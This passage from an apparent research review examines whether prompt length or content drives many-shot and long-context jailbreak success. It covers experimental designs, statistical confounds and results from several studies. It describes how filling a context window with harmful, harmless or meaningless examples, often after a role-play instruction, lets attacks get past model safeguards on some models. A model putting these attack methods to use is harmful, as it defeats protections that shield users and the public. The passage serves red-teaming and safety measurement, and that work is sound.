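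Some experiments have found curves of this kind. In the Aithos experiment, Claude Haiku 3 broke the rules most often when the prompt was about as long as the original published scenario, and less often when it was much shorter or much longer. The researchers suspect that published test prompts can affect a model's behaviour by getting into its training data. If that happened here, the peak would have little to do with length itself. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* reports a more complicated curve, with an early weak point, a decline and a rebound.

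*Non-Monotonicity and Catastrophic Risk of Prompt Interventions in Adversarial LLM Control* analysed a contest in which 247 participants wrote prompts to attack and defend models. In more than 1,000 cases where a participant added text to a prompt, the median change in score was zero. But between 11% and 17% of the additions led to a severe collapse in performance, which the median alone would not reveal. For attack prompts, the damage fell with moderate additions and then rose sharply with large ones. The participants chose what to add, so these changes could come from content as well as length.

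### Narrow ranges of length

A correlation between prompt length and jailbreak success depends on how widely the lengths vary. If success rose steadily from 10% for the shortest prompts to 50% at 100,000 tokens, a study with lengths spread evenly over that range would find a correlation of about 0.25. If the study stopped at 10,000 tokens, success would rise only from 10% to 14%, and the correlation would be about 0.04. An 80% chance of detecting that smaller correlation would require more than 6,000 independent prompts.

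Researchers often have to extrapolate from short prompts to long ones. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) tested how well models find harmful sentences in inputs of 600 to 6,000 tokens, and expects the trends to continue at greater lengths. That may be right, but 6,000 tokens is less than 1% of GPT-6 Astra's context window.

The lower end of the range also matters. Lu and colleagues gave models the same kinds of instructions with contexts of different lengths. GPT-4o's share of safe answers dropped sharply with the first 500 words of context, then hardly changed as they added more. The Llama 3.1 models' share kept falling. A study of GPT-4o that began at 500 words would therefore have missed the drop and found almost no relation with length.

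Length may not have caused the drop. Lu and colleagues built the contexts by choosing the paragraphs most relevant to the safety topic first, so that shorter contexts would lose as little information as possible. GPT-4o may therefore have responded to the more relevant material in the first 500 words rather than to the number of words. Alternatively, extra length may have made it less safe while the falling average relevance made it safer, which would also produce a flat line.

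### Effects that cancel

Pooling results from different models can produce a zero correlation even when prompt length predicts success in each model. Suppose one model's success rate rises from 20% with short prompts to 60% with long ones, while another's falls from 60% to 20%. If a researcher pools equal numbers of short and long prompts from each model, the success rate is 40% at both lengths and the correlation is zero, although the correlations within the two models are 0.41 and −0.41. Opposite trends do occur in practice. For example, as researchers add filler, some models refuse more often and others less often.

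Pooling different attack methods can hide an effect in the same way. *LARGO* (2025) reports how often an automated attack succeeded on Llama 2 7B with different amounts of added text. Success was 13.0% with 50 tokens, 19.5% with 100, 42.0% with 200 and 65.0% with 300. Now imagine combining equal numbers of these prompts with as many prompts from an invented second method, which always adds 500 tokens and succeeds 23% of the time. The correlation between added length and success falls to almost exactly zero, although success within the first method rises fivefold. The weaker content of the longest prompts has offset the trend. (The trend in LARGO need not be an effect of length alone, since its researchers suggest that a longer addition has more capacity for the patterns that trigger a jailbreak.)

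Pooling can also create a relation, as it did with the plain requests and role-play prompts in the previous section. *D-REX* (2025) examined the length of models' reasoning before they answer, rather than prompt length. Models that wrote longer reasoning were more vulnerable to jailbreaks. But when the researchers divided each model's attempts into five groups by reasoning length, they found no consistent trend and concluded that the relation across models was probably not causal.

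A correlation near zero in one model may not hold in another, even if it is estimated precisely. *Before the Last Token* (2026) calculated correlations between prompt length and a score designed to detect jailbreaks from a model's internal state. On a set of 900 jailbreak prompts, the correlation was −0.03 for Mistral 7B, 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.25 for OLMo3 7B. If the prompts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Mistral would run from about −0.10 to 0.04, well below the other two values. Even for Mistral, the correlation was 0.30 on XSTest, a set of prompts used to test for needless refusals. These correlations concern the detection score, not attack success, but they show how much a result can depend on the model and the type of prompt.

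Two effects of length can cancel even within a single model and a single kind of prompt, if longer prompts make the model more likely to comply but less able to give useful answers. Suppose that with short prompts a model complies 40% of the time, and 90% of those answers are useful. With long prompts it complies 60% of the time, but only 60% of those answers are useful. The attack success rate is 36% in both cases.

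Some evidence supports the loss of ability. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) compared models' performance on ordinary tests with and without jailbreaks. Performance fell more under jailbreaks that added more tokens, with a Spearman correlation of 0.69 between added tokens and the loss. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the correlation was 0.85. The paper used token count as a stand-in for complexity, so elaborate encodings may explain part of the loss. The coefficient measures how consistently the loss grew, not how large it was. The paper's main claim is that frontier models keep their capabilities under jailbreaks, so the offset may be small for them.

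### What a precise null would support

A null result would be informative if the study avoided these problems. The study would need many different requests, at prompt lengths from a few hundred tokens to hundreds of thousands, and a judge that can tell useful answers from vague ones. At the shortest length, some attacks would have to succeed and others fail, so that the success rate could rise or fall as prompts got longer. The request would have to stay in a comparable position, because *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) found that its position affects success in long prompts. Finally, the success rate would have to stay within a narrow margin at every length when each model and each type of content is analysed separately.

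If the added text were neutral filler, a zero correlation would refute the strong length explanation for the models tested. It would count against the weak length explanation only if the success rate also stayed the same as length increased for hostile prompts that already work some of the time.

Such a result would fit the semantic explanation, but a zero correlation in an ordinary collection of prompts would not. Longer prompts in such a collection usually contain more persuasive content, so they should succeed more often if the semantic explanation is right.

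Even a null result from a well-designed study might not apply to other models. Some developers use adversarial training, which trains a model on attack prompts so that it learns to resist them. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* studied attacks that append text to a request. It argues, from experiments and a mathematical analysis of a simplified model, that resisting appended text of length M requires training only on appended text whose length grows with √M. By that estimate, resisting appended text four times as long would require doubling the length used in training. A model trained this way might show no effect of length up to some point, while another model might already be vulnerable at the same lengths.

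A zero correlation in a collection of real prompts can still help show whether length is useful for detecting attacks. If the prompts that reach a company's model succeed equally often at every length, flagging the long ones will find successful attacks no better than flagging prompts at random. This holds even if length has an effect but differences in content offset it. But the company would not know whether this offset would last, because attackers could start sending longer prompts without weakening their content.

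## Comparisons that separate length from content

Researchers cannot separate length from content in prompts that other people have already written. They have to build their own prompts and change one thing at a time, but length is a difficult thing to change. Let h be the number of tokens in the harmful part of a prompt, b the number before it and a the number after it. The length of the whole prompt is then:

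L = b + h + a

A longer prompt (larger L) must have more text before the request (b), more text after it (a), or more harmful text (h). Adding text before the request moves it further from the start, and adding text after it moves it further from the end. The harmful share, h / L, also falls unless h grows at least in proportion to L.

Added tokens always add content, so no experiment can change length alone. But different designs change different things along with length, so an effect that appears in several designs is more likely to come from length itself.

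### Five designs

| Design | Held fixed | Varied | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same request, growing filler | Request, type of filler | Length | Harmful share, distance to the start or end |
| Same length, different filler | Length, position, harmful share | What the filler conveys | Format and familiarity of the filler |
| Same length, fewer and longer shots | Length, space taken up by shots | Number of shots | Detail in each shot |
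| Harmful part repeated to fill the prompt | Harmful share | Length | Amount of harmful text, repetition |
| Request moved within the prompt | Length, harmful share | Position | Distance to both ends |

Adding more and more filler to a prompt is the most direct test of the strong length explanation, which predicts that even neutral text will raise the success rate. But the rate could also rise because the harmful request makes up a smaller share of the prompt or because its position changes. Putting all the filler before the request keeps it at the end, but moves it further from the system prompt, the operator's instructions at the start of a conversation, which may include safety rules.

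Shortening a long prompt may remove something important. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) compared two ways of cutting text on BABILong, a benchmark of questions about facts hidden in long documents. Cutting from the middle regardless of content lowered scores. Removing only irrelevant text, down to a quarter of the original length, raised a Claude Haiku model's score from 0.196 to 0.279. Similarly, a jailbreak may stop working after a cut because it has lost its persuasive part rather than because it is shorter.

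Comparing different fillers of the same length can refute the strong length explanation, under which they should all have the same effect, but it cannot show how large any effect of length is. The fillers may also differ in unintended ways. *Score × Decoder* (2026), a paper on reducing false statements by language models, compared a countdown of numbers with a row of dots. On a model without chat training, the countdown improved both performance measures, while the dots had at most a weak effect on one. The researchers suggest that countdowns are familiar to the model from its training text.

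Some models are more sensitive to filler than others. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) added four kinds of irrelevant padding to a spelling test. The performance of Google's Gemini models varied little, but English text badly hurt that of some other models. Testing several fillers at several lengths is safer. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) did this for maths problems, using other problems with solutions, those same problems without solutions, and unrelated prose as fillers, at 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

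If a researcher fills the same space with fewer, longer examples, total length cannot explain any difference in success. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* filled a window of 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples, so the average example had about 1,000, 250 or 60 tokens. However, a longer example can demonstrate compliance in more detail, which could make up for having fewer of them.

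Repeating the harmful part until it fills the prompt removes dilution, because the harmful share is 100% at every length. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested safety classifiers with this design and with growing amounts of filler. The weakness of repetition is that the extra copies can hide an effect of length. For example, a classifier with an independent 10% chance of noticing each copy of a harmful request would notice at least one of 20 copies 88% of the time. A fall in detection despite the extra copies is therefore good evidence that length matters, but steady detection doesn't rule out an effect of length.

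Moving the request within a prompt of fixed length shows how much position could distort a test of length. Chen and colleagues placed the harmful passage at five points, from the start of the prompt to the end. If position changes the jailbreak success rate by 20 percentage points in a long prompt, a researcher who leaves the request at the start and adds filler after it may be measuring the effect of the request's distance from the end of the prompt rather than the effect of length.

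### The search for empty filler

The closest attempts to vary length alone come from research on models' ability, not their safety. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) gave models maths, coding and multiple-choice questions, with filler between the relevant information and the question. In one version, the filler was only whitespace. In another, they masked the filler so that the model could not use it, but it still took up positions in the context. With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy fell by at least 7.9 percentage points on every task for both models tested, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 50 points on two of the four tasks.

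Du and colleagues also put the information right before the question, with all the whitespace in front of both, to keep the distance between the information and the question constant. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points. They concluded that input length itself hurts performance.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes the evidence from masking. Models had to recall a four-digit code from one sentence in a long prompt. With about 32,000 tokens of neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time, depending on the text. When Liu masked the same text, the model's accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%. Liu argues that masking creates long gaps in position that never occur in training, so the drop in accuracy should not count as an effect of length.

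Whitespace also does more than add length. On multiple-choice questions, about 4,000 tokens of neutral text lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, while the same amount of whitespace lowered it to 36.0%. The model may have responded to the unusual run of thousands of spaces.

Liu recommends that any claim about length include a control with visible, neutral text in the same positions. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from small models, and Liu did not test visible filler on multiple-choice questions at greater lengths. Neither paper measured refusals or jailbreaks, and filler that leaves a model's recall intact could still weaken its safeguards.

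### A two-by-two example

Suppose a researcher puts the same harmful requests at the end of four kinds of prompt. The text before the request is either short or long, and either neutral (encyclopaedia articles) or hostile (examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests). The success rates are invented.

| Surroundings | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
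| Neutral | 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| Hostile | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Effect of content | 18 points | 46 points | 28 points |

The extra length adds 2 points when the surrounding text is neutral and 30 when it is hostile. The 28-point difference is the interaction, which measures how much the effect of length depends on content. The average effect of length is 16 points, which is far from the effect in either case. With 100 independent requests in each cell, the 95% interval around the interaction is about ±13 points.

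These results would count against the strong length explanation, since a hundredfold increase in neutral text has little effect. They would fit the weak form, but the semantic explanation predicts the same table, because the long hostile prompts contain 100 times as many examples as the short ones.

To separate the effect of length from that of content, the researcher needs a fifth kind of prompt, with 99,000 tokens of neutral text followed by the original 1,000 hostile tokens and the request. If this prompt succeeds 22% of the time, length accounts for only 2 points of the 30-point rise, and the additional examples account for the other 28. If it succeeds 48% of the time, length accounts for nearly the whole rise.

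Liu's experiment has the same complication. In some prompts, the filler consisted of sentences like the one the model had to recall, and some of these contradicted it by giving a different number for the same code. Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse as these prompts got longer, but the average number of contradictions also grew, from 3.2 at 2,048 tokens to 50.5 at 32,768. Among prompts of 2,048 tokens, the model gave the right answer a lower probability with each additional contradiction. Contradictions could therefore explain much of the decline that seemed to come from length.

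### The logistic model

With more lengths and several models, the researcher can fit a logistic regression instead of subtracting percentages. For request i and model j, it is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂c + β₃xc + uᵢ + vⱼ

Here p is the probability that the attack succeeds, and the left side is the log-odds of success. Length is measured as x = log₁₀(L / 1,000), which is 0 at 1,000 tokens and 2 at 100,000. The content variable c is 0 for neutral surrounding text and 1 for hostile text. The terms uᵢ and vⱼ let the success rate vary by request and by model, respectively.

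Without uᵢ and vⱼ, fitting the model to the four invented success rates gives β₀ = −3.89, β₁ = 0.36, β₂ = 2.51 and β₃ = 0.34. A tenfold increase in neutral text multiplies the odds of success by e^0.36, or about 1.4. When the text is hostile, the exponent is β₁ + β₃, and the same increase roughly doubles the odds. β₂ is the effect of hostile content at 1,000 tokens. If x were log₁₀(L), β₂ would instead be the effect in a one-token prompt, which is meaningless.

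An interaction can appear on one scale and not on another. If length multiplied the odds of success by the same factor in both kinds of surroundings, the long hostile prompts would succeed about 34% of the time and β₃ would be zero. But length would still add 14 percentage points in hostile surroundings and only 2 in neutral ones. Researchers should report both scales, because a company that runs the model will care mostly about the percentages.

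The model needs changes in some common situations. If plain requests never succeed, their log odds of success are minus infinity and the ordinary fit fails, so the researcher has to add a penalty that keeps the coefficients finite. If the success rate might rise and then fall as prompts get longer, the model should treat length as a set of categories.

The terms uᵢ and vⱼ also leave the effect of length the same for every request and every model. The researcher can relax this by letting β₁ vary between requests and between models. With only four or five models, it is better to fit each one separately, because so few give a poor estimate of how much models vary in general.

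### Further controls

A model that completes fewer harmful tasks in long prompts may be safer or just less able. Testing it on harmless tasks of the same length and difficulty helps to show which. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave both kinds of task to AI agents, models that use tools over several steps. With 200,000 random tokens added as padding after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, and its score on harmful tasks fell to a third. But its score on harmless tasks also fell, from 80% to 40%, so refusals explain only part of the drop. Grok 4 Fast refused less often as padding grew, but by 200,000 tokens it scored zero even on harmless tasks, so its lower refusal rate does not show that it had become more dangerous.

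Harmless requests used as a control for refusals need the same surrounding text as the harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues took the sentence that usually introduces an encoded attack and added it to requests written in plain English. With that sentence, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 10% to 83% on harmless requests and from 93% to 99% on harmful ones. A small amount of added text can thus change how a model treats harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

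The order of the examples or filler passages can also affect the result, so each prompt needs several random orders. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* used five. Repeated runs are useful even when the order stays the same. Zhang and colleagues set their models to choose the most probable token every time, but 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed when they reran a test.

A study should name one tokeniser and use it for every prompt. The longest inputs in LongGuard have 32,768 words, which is about 44,000 tokens by OpenAI's rule of thumb, so mistaking words for tokens would underestimate their length by a quarter. Counting tokens also lets researchers match prompt lengths exactly. *Rift* (2026) compared a model's internal activity when it answered honestly and when it followed instructions to lie. The instructions to lie were longer, so the researchers added filler to the honest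 prompts until the token counts matched. The filler raised the study's measure for the honest prompts from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for the lies, so added tokens accounted for about a quarter of the original difference.

Researchers need to check the judge's accuracy at every prompt length. Lu and colleagues tested their judge on 500 labelled answers to long-context tasks and found that it was right 92% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-4o alone. But an overall figure can hide errors that become more common as prompts get longer. If no attack succeeded at any length, but the judge mistook 5% of failures for successes with short prompts and 15% with long ones, the measured success rate would rise from 5% to 15%.

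Answer length can also bias a judge. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) tested for this by pairing the same harmful requests with a short refusal and with a refusal padded with empty text. The judge gave both refusals the safest rating.

### A length-matched null

Even short prompts can differ enough in length to mislead a test. Zhang and colleagues studied whether models refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones on the same themes. Their 100 harmful requests averaged 86.0 characters and their 100 harmless ones 73.8. They report an area under the curve (AUROC) of 0.654 for length alone, which means that a classifier given one random request from each set could identify the harmful one about 65% of the time by choosing the longer.

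A permutation test is a common way to check whether two sets differ by more than chance. The researcher shuffles the labels "harmful" and "harmless" many times and counts how often the shuffled labels produce a difference as large as the real one. But shuffling also breaks the link between label and length, so the test cannot show whether harm or length caused the difference.

Consider an invented model that refuses 20% of short prompts and 80% of long ones, whatever they ask for.

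| | Short prompts | Long prompts | Refused overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 30 | 65% |
| Harmless | 30 | 10 | 35% |

The model seems to refuse harmful prompts 30 percentage points more often, although harm has no effect on its refusals. Shuffling the labels across all prompts would produce a difference this large less than 2% of the time, so the result would look significant. Shuffling them only among prompts of similar length fixes this. Every shuffle then labels 10 short and 30 long prompts "harmful", and the average difference is 30 points. The observed difference matches this average, so the test correctly shows no significant effect of harm.

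Zhang and colleagues first tried to correct for length by subtracting an AUROC of 0.654 from their refusal measures, which made no sense because an AUROC and a refusal rate are on different scales. They then shuffled labels within length bands instead. For three of their four models, the difference in refusals between harmful and harmless encoded requests was 13 to 43 points larger than length could explain. The fourth model refused both equally often. Matching the requests by length changed the measured differences by at most 2.4 points. Measuring length in tokens instead of characters also made little difference, although the encoding roughly quadrupled the number of tokens per character.

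A researcher can test jailbreaks in the same way, by shuffling the labels "hostile" and "neutral" within length bands. This works only if hostile and neutral prompts overlap in length. If every hostile prompt has 50,000 tokens and every neutral one has 50, each band contains only one kind, and shuffling changes nothing.

### A checklist for claims about length

1. Which tokeniser counted the tokens, and what range of lengths did the study cover?
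2. Did the researchers try several kinds of filler, including ordinary, visible text?
3. How did the harmful share, the amount of harmful text and the position of the request change as the prompts grew?
4. Did the hostile content stay the same when the length changed?
5. How did the models handle harmless requests and tasks at the same lengths?
6. Was the judge equally accurate for short and long prompts?
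7. Does the effect appear in each model separately, and across different requests and random orders?
8. If the study compares two sets of prompts, does the difference remain among prompts of similar length?

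## Many-shot prompts: token count against the examples themselves

Anthropic attributes many-shot jailbreaking to the examples in the prompt. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* attributes it mainly to context length, but its tables support that conclusion for some models and contradict it for others.

### The power law

Anthropic ran most of its tests on Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. On requests involving violence, deception, discrimination and regulated goods, the attack failed completely with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256. The rate of harmful answers was still rising at the longest prompts tested, which had nearly 70,000 tokens.

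The researchers also measured the probability that the model assigned to particular harmful answers. This measure can detect a change even when the model almost never gives such an answer. They found that it followed a power law in the number of shots, n:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n shots)] = C n^(−α) + K

The left side is the negative log-probability of a harmful answer, averaged over requests, so a lower value means a more effective attack. C sets the starting level, and α sets how quickly additional shots take effect. K is the level the curve approaches as the number of shots grows.

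Suppose, with invented values, that C is 10, α is 0.5 and K is 0. The typical probability of a harmful answer (the geometric mean over requests) is then about 1% with 5 shots, 8% with 16, 29% with 64 and 54% with 256. A researcher who counted only successes might think the attack suddenly starts working somewhere after 16 shots, although the probability rises smoothly.

### The in-context learning account

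The main evidence that many-shot jailbreaking is a case of in-context learning is that harmless tasks also follow a power law. As the researchers added worked examples of trivia, logic and common-sense questions, the model's negative log-probability for the right answer fell as a power of the number of examples. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a larger exponent α on many tasks, so they learned faster from the examples and needed fewer of them to reach a given chance of a harmful answer.

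The similar curves are suggestive, but log-probability is an imperfect predictor of whether an attack works. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* points out that negative log-probability tends to fall in longer contexts anyway. In its test of Llama 3.1 8B, negative log-probability fell steadily as shots were added, while the attack success rate stayed near zero for most shot counts.

A comparison of topics gives more direct evidence that the examples matter. Anthropic put examples on other topics before requests about deception. The attack failed when all the examples concerned discrimination, but when they came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with examples about deception. Most of the other categories showed the same pattern. The number of examples cannot explain this difference, and length is unlikely to, unless the discrimination examples happened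 to be much shorter. The model seems to have generalised from varied examples but not from examples on a single topic.

### Why the power law does not separate shots from tokens

If every shot has t tokens, a prompt with n shots has a length of about L = nt. Substituting n = L/t into the first term of the power law gives:

C n^(−α) = (C t^α) L^(−α)

This is also a power law, with the same exponent α but a different constant. A curve fitted to token count will therefore fit exactly as well as one fitted to shot count, unless the researchers also vary t.

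One of Anthropic's results shows that a many-shot prompt doesn't have to be very long to work. On yes-or-no questions about harmful personality traits, around 128 shots were enough for all five models tested to adopt the harmful behaviour, including Llama 2 70B, whose context window held only 4,096 tokens. But giving a harmful yes-or-no answer is much easier than writing harmful instructions, so comparing this result with the 70,000-token prompts would mix the effect of length with the effect of task difficulty.

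### An experiment with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* varied the length and number of shots separately, along with their content. Each prompt had an instruction, then a body of examples or other text, then one harmful request. The paper used 50 requests, chosen because Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o refused to answer them when asked directly.

The main tests covered six open models from 2024: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen 2.5 7B, 14B and 72B. The error bars show variation across the five random orders of the examples, but not the variation expected with other requests. For a success rate of 50% on 50 requests, the 95% interval is about ±14 points, so only large differences between conditions are informative.

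GPT-4o graded the answers. It was 96% accurate on a labelled sample, but the researchers told it to judge whether the model had accepted or refused the request, not whether the answer was useful. This is especially concerning near the limit of the context window, where they did not use harmless tasks to check whether the models still worked properly.

### The three-phase curve

The first experiment used varied harmful shots and three instructions: a harmless one, a role-play jailbreak and a more explicit jailbreak. With the two jailbreaks, the researchers report an early peak at about 512 to 1,024 tokens, a decline, and a rebound near the maximum length.

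Llama 3.1 70B shows all three phases clearly. With the role-play instruction, it fulfilled 3% of requests with no shots, 49% with two, none with 16 and 85% with 512. But Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 10% with two shots and stayed at zero from four shots onwards. Llama 3.2 3B also ended at zero. Of the six models, only Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B had a large rebound.

The harmless instruction produced no early peak. Llama 3.1 70B stayed at or below 6% up to 256 shots, then jumped to 78% with 512. The early peak and the decline therefore seem to depend on the hostile instruction, possibly because it comes at the start of the prompt. Every added shot moves it further from the request, which may weaken its influence. That would be an effect of distance from the instruction, not of length itself.

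The late rise is also hard to attribute to a specific number of tokens. All six models had a maximum context of about 128,000 tokens, so the experiment cannot show whether they became vulnerable at that length or when their windows were nearly full. In a model with a million-token window, these would be very different lengths. The researchers also changed how the Qwen models represent positions, following the recommended settings for long prompts, which may have affected those models' results near the limit.

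### The same length with different numbers of shots

The most direct test of shot count against token count compared sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 harmful shots, each meant to fill the context window. The researchers also tested smaller numbers of shots from each set, so readers can compare prompts with the same number of shots or roughly the same length.

The clearest evidence for length comes from Qwen 2.5 7B. Attacks with 128 shots succeeded 92% of the time when the shots were long enough to fill the context window, 4% when they took up about 32,000 tokens, and 2% when they took up about 8,000. The number of shots therefore does not determine success on its own.

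The results for Llama 3.1 70B are more mixed. The table compares the three sets at similar lengths, calculated from the average shot sizes that the researchers aimed for. (Their list of dataset sizes shows a set of 1,024 shots instead of 2,048, so the lengths in the last column are less certain.)

| Approximate length in tokens | Long shots | Medium shots | Short shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 shot: 61% | 4 shots: 34% | 16 shots: 73% |
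| 8,000 | 8 shots: 6% | 32 shots: 2% | 128 shots: 68% |
| 32,000 | 32 shots: 2% | 128 shots: 4% | 512 shots: 23% |
| 128,000 | 128 shots: 88% | 512 shots: 85% | 2,048 shots: 80% |

The number of shots hardly matters at the full length but seems to matter a great deal at 8,000 tokens. The researchers conclude that the density of shots affects only the point at which the decline begins. That describes the curves fairly well, but it understates the difference at a given length. Token count alone does not predict whether an 8,000-token prompt will have a success rate of 2% or 68%.

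The difference at 8,000 tokens could come from the number of shots, their content, or both, but not from the total token count.

### Eight ways to fill the window

The researchers then kept the role-play instruction but replaced the varied harmful shots with harmless questions and answers, an equal mixture of harmful and harmless ones, essays, or meaningless text arranged either as prose or as questions and answers. They also repeated a single harmful or harmless shot 512 times. All the sets were designed to reach about 128,000 tokens. The table gives success rates at full length for the three models that varied most.

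| Text before the request | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied harmful shots | 87% | 14% | 85% |
| Harmful and harmless shots | 50% | 1% | 68% |
| Varied harmless shots | 71% | 4% | 33% |
| Meaningless shots | 10% | 12% | 76% |
| Essays | 68% | 16% | 15% |
| Meaningless prose | 18% | 27% | 95% |
| One harmful shot, repeated | 4% | 0% | 79% |
| One harmless shot, repeated | 8% | 0% | 85% |

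The other three models stayed below 14% with every kind of text in the table.

The column for Llama 3.1 70B has the best evidence for the researchers' view. Six of the eight kinds of text, including meaningless text, gave success rates above two thirds. The meaningless text worked better than 512 harmful examples, which should not have happened if the model had simply been learning from examples of compliance.

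But the content still made a large difference. On Llama 3.1 70B, the success rate was 15% with essays and 95% with meaningless prose of the same length. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 68% with essays and 18% with meaningless prose. The four least effective kinds of text on Qwen 2.5 7B were the two meaningless ones and the two repeated ones. That model apparently became vulnerable when the text was varied and meaningful, whether or not it was harmful. Length alone predicts neither the differences between kinds of text on each model nor the change of order between models.

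The hostile instruction also limits what these results can show. Every prompt in the table began with a role-play jailbreak, so the meaningless text did not get past the models' safeguards alone. The researchers tested the harmless instruction only with harmful shots, never with harmless text, the combination that would best test the strong length explanation.

### Length with neutral prose

The essays provide a fairer test of the weak length explanation because they add neutral text to a prompt that is already hostile. On Llama 3.1 70B, success rose from 3% with about 500 tokens to 91% with about 8,000, then fell to 15% at full length. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 4% to 44% over the same range, then fell to zero. Qwen 2.5 72B rose from 4% to 29%, then fell to 9% at full length.

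A rise of 88 points on Llama 3.1 70B is far too large to be chance. It shows that neutral text can strengthen a hostile instruction, as the weak form predicts. But going from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens undid most of the gain. It is also unclear whether the number of tokens caused the rise, since the essays separated the instruction from the request. Putting the instruction after the essays, next to the request, could have tested this.

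### Harmful and harmless shots

At shorter lengths, harmless examples often worked better than harmful ones. With eight examples, or about 2,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B fulfilled 90% of the requests after harmless examples and 4% after harmful ones. At full length, it fulfilled 33% after harmless examples and 85% after harmful ones. The paper claims that harmless examples gave higher success in the Llama models at all context lengths, but its appendix contradicts this.

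The researchers infer that the models learn a general tendency to answer, rather than harmful behaviour specifically. That could explain why harmless examples work at all, but not why eight harmful examples worked so much worse, since they also show an assistant answering every question. Perhaps the model had learned to recognise the harmful examples as an attack, since Meta had reported improving Llama 3.1's defences against many-shot jailbreaking with further training on examples.

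A comparison with a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful ones, supports this interpretation. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, harmful shots raised the success rate and harmless ones did not, as Anthropic's account predicts. The tuned version resisted harmful shots better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Both versions received text of the same length, so their different responses must come from training and from what the examples contain.

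### Topics and repeated examples

The researchers also compared harmful shots on six topics, including crime, privacy and discrimination, and found that none was consistently more effective across models. Within a single model, however, the topic could matter a great deal. Llama 3.1 70B fulfilled all the requests after 916 shots about crime but only 43% of them after 971 shots about discrimination, although the two sets differed in length by 38 tokens.

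Results for Llama 3.2 3B varied even more. With 256 shots, which took up about 30,000 to 39,000 tokens, the attack's success rate ranged from 32% to 100% depending on the topic. When the prompt filled the context window, the rate was zero for every topic, so longer prompts did not consistently make this model more vulnerable.

Unlike Anthropic, the researchers did not find that examples on mixed topics worked better than examples on a single topic. They suggest the source of the examples may explain the difference. They used mostly public datasets, while Anthropic generated new examples with a model not trained to avoid harm. Examples that were already in a model's training data may have less effect on it. The tests also differed in that Anthropic's single-topic examples were always about a different topic from the request.

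Another check is to repeat a single shot, which keeps the number of shots and the length the same but removes the variety. Llama 3.1 70B was almost as vulnerable to one harmful shot repeated 512 times as to 512 different ones. But on Qwen 2.5 7B, repetition reduced the attack's success rate from 87% to 4%.

The appendix gives similar results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had a much larger context window than the six main models. The attack succeeded 31.1% of the time with 512 varied harmful shots, 0.8% with one harmful shot repeated 512 times, and 3.0% with one harmless shot repeated. If the test used the same 50 requests, the 30-point gap between varied and repeated harmful shots has a 95% interval of about ±13 points.

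The prompts were designed to be equally long, but the paper doesn't give exact lengths for the repeated sets. A modest mismatch is unlikely to explain the gap between repeated and varied shots, because success on Gemini fell from 14% to below 1% as the researchers added more copies of the harmful shot. Even the varied shots were most effective early, at 46% with four shots, and success did not rise sharply near 128,000 tokens. This fits the possibility that the late rise in other models comes from a nearly full context window.

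### Changing the proportion of harmful shots

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, September 2026) varied the number of harmful shots while keeping the total fixed. It tested seven models that accept both text and images, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each prompt had eight shots, of which two, four, six or all eight were harmful. In the others, the assistant behaved safely. Additional tests used no shots, or four harmful shots and no safe ones. GPT-5 judged whether the answers were harmful.

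The table shows attack success rates for three of the models on the text version of the attack.

| Harmful shots | Safe shots | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.8% | 19.3% | 21.5% |
| 2 | 6 | 12.2% | 16.5% | 25.8% |
| 4 | 4 | 28.6% | 30.1% | 38.5% |
| 6 | 2 | 34.8% | 36.1% | 50.3% |
| 8 | 0 | 35.7% | 40.1% | 53.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 29.2% | 37.6% | 43.5% |

In eight-shot prompts, success rose with the proportion of harmful shots on all seven models, and also in the image and mixed versions of the attack. These prompts are only roughly equal in length, because harmful and safe shots can differ in size. Still, length is unlikely to explain a rise that roughly doubled or tripled success on these three models.

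However, the proportion and the amount of harmful text rose together. Comparing four harmful shots alone with four harmful and four safe ones helps separate the two, because the amount of harmful text stays the same. Adding the safe shots made the prompt longer but lowered success in all 21 combinations of model and attack type, by 5.5 points on average.

The researchers explain the results with a model of competing evidence. They treat a language model as if it had a safe mode and a harmful mode, with each shot as evidence for one or the other. For k shots with a harmful proportion r, the log-odds of the harmful mode are:

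log-odds = L₀ + k(rα − (1 − r)β)

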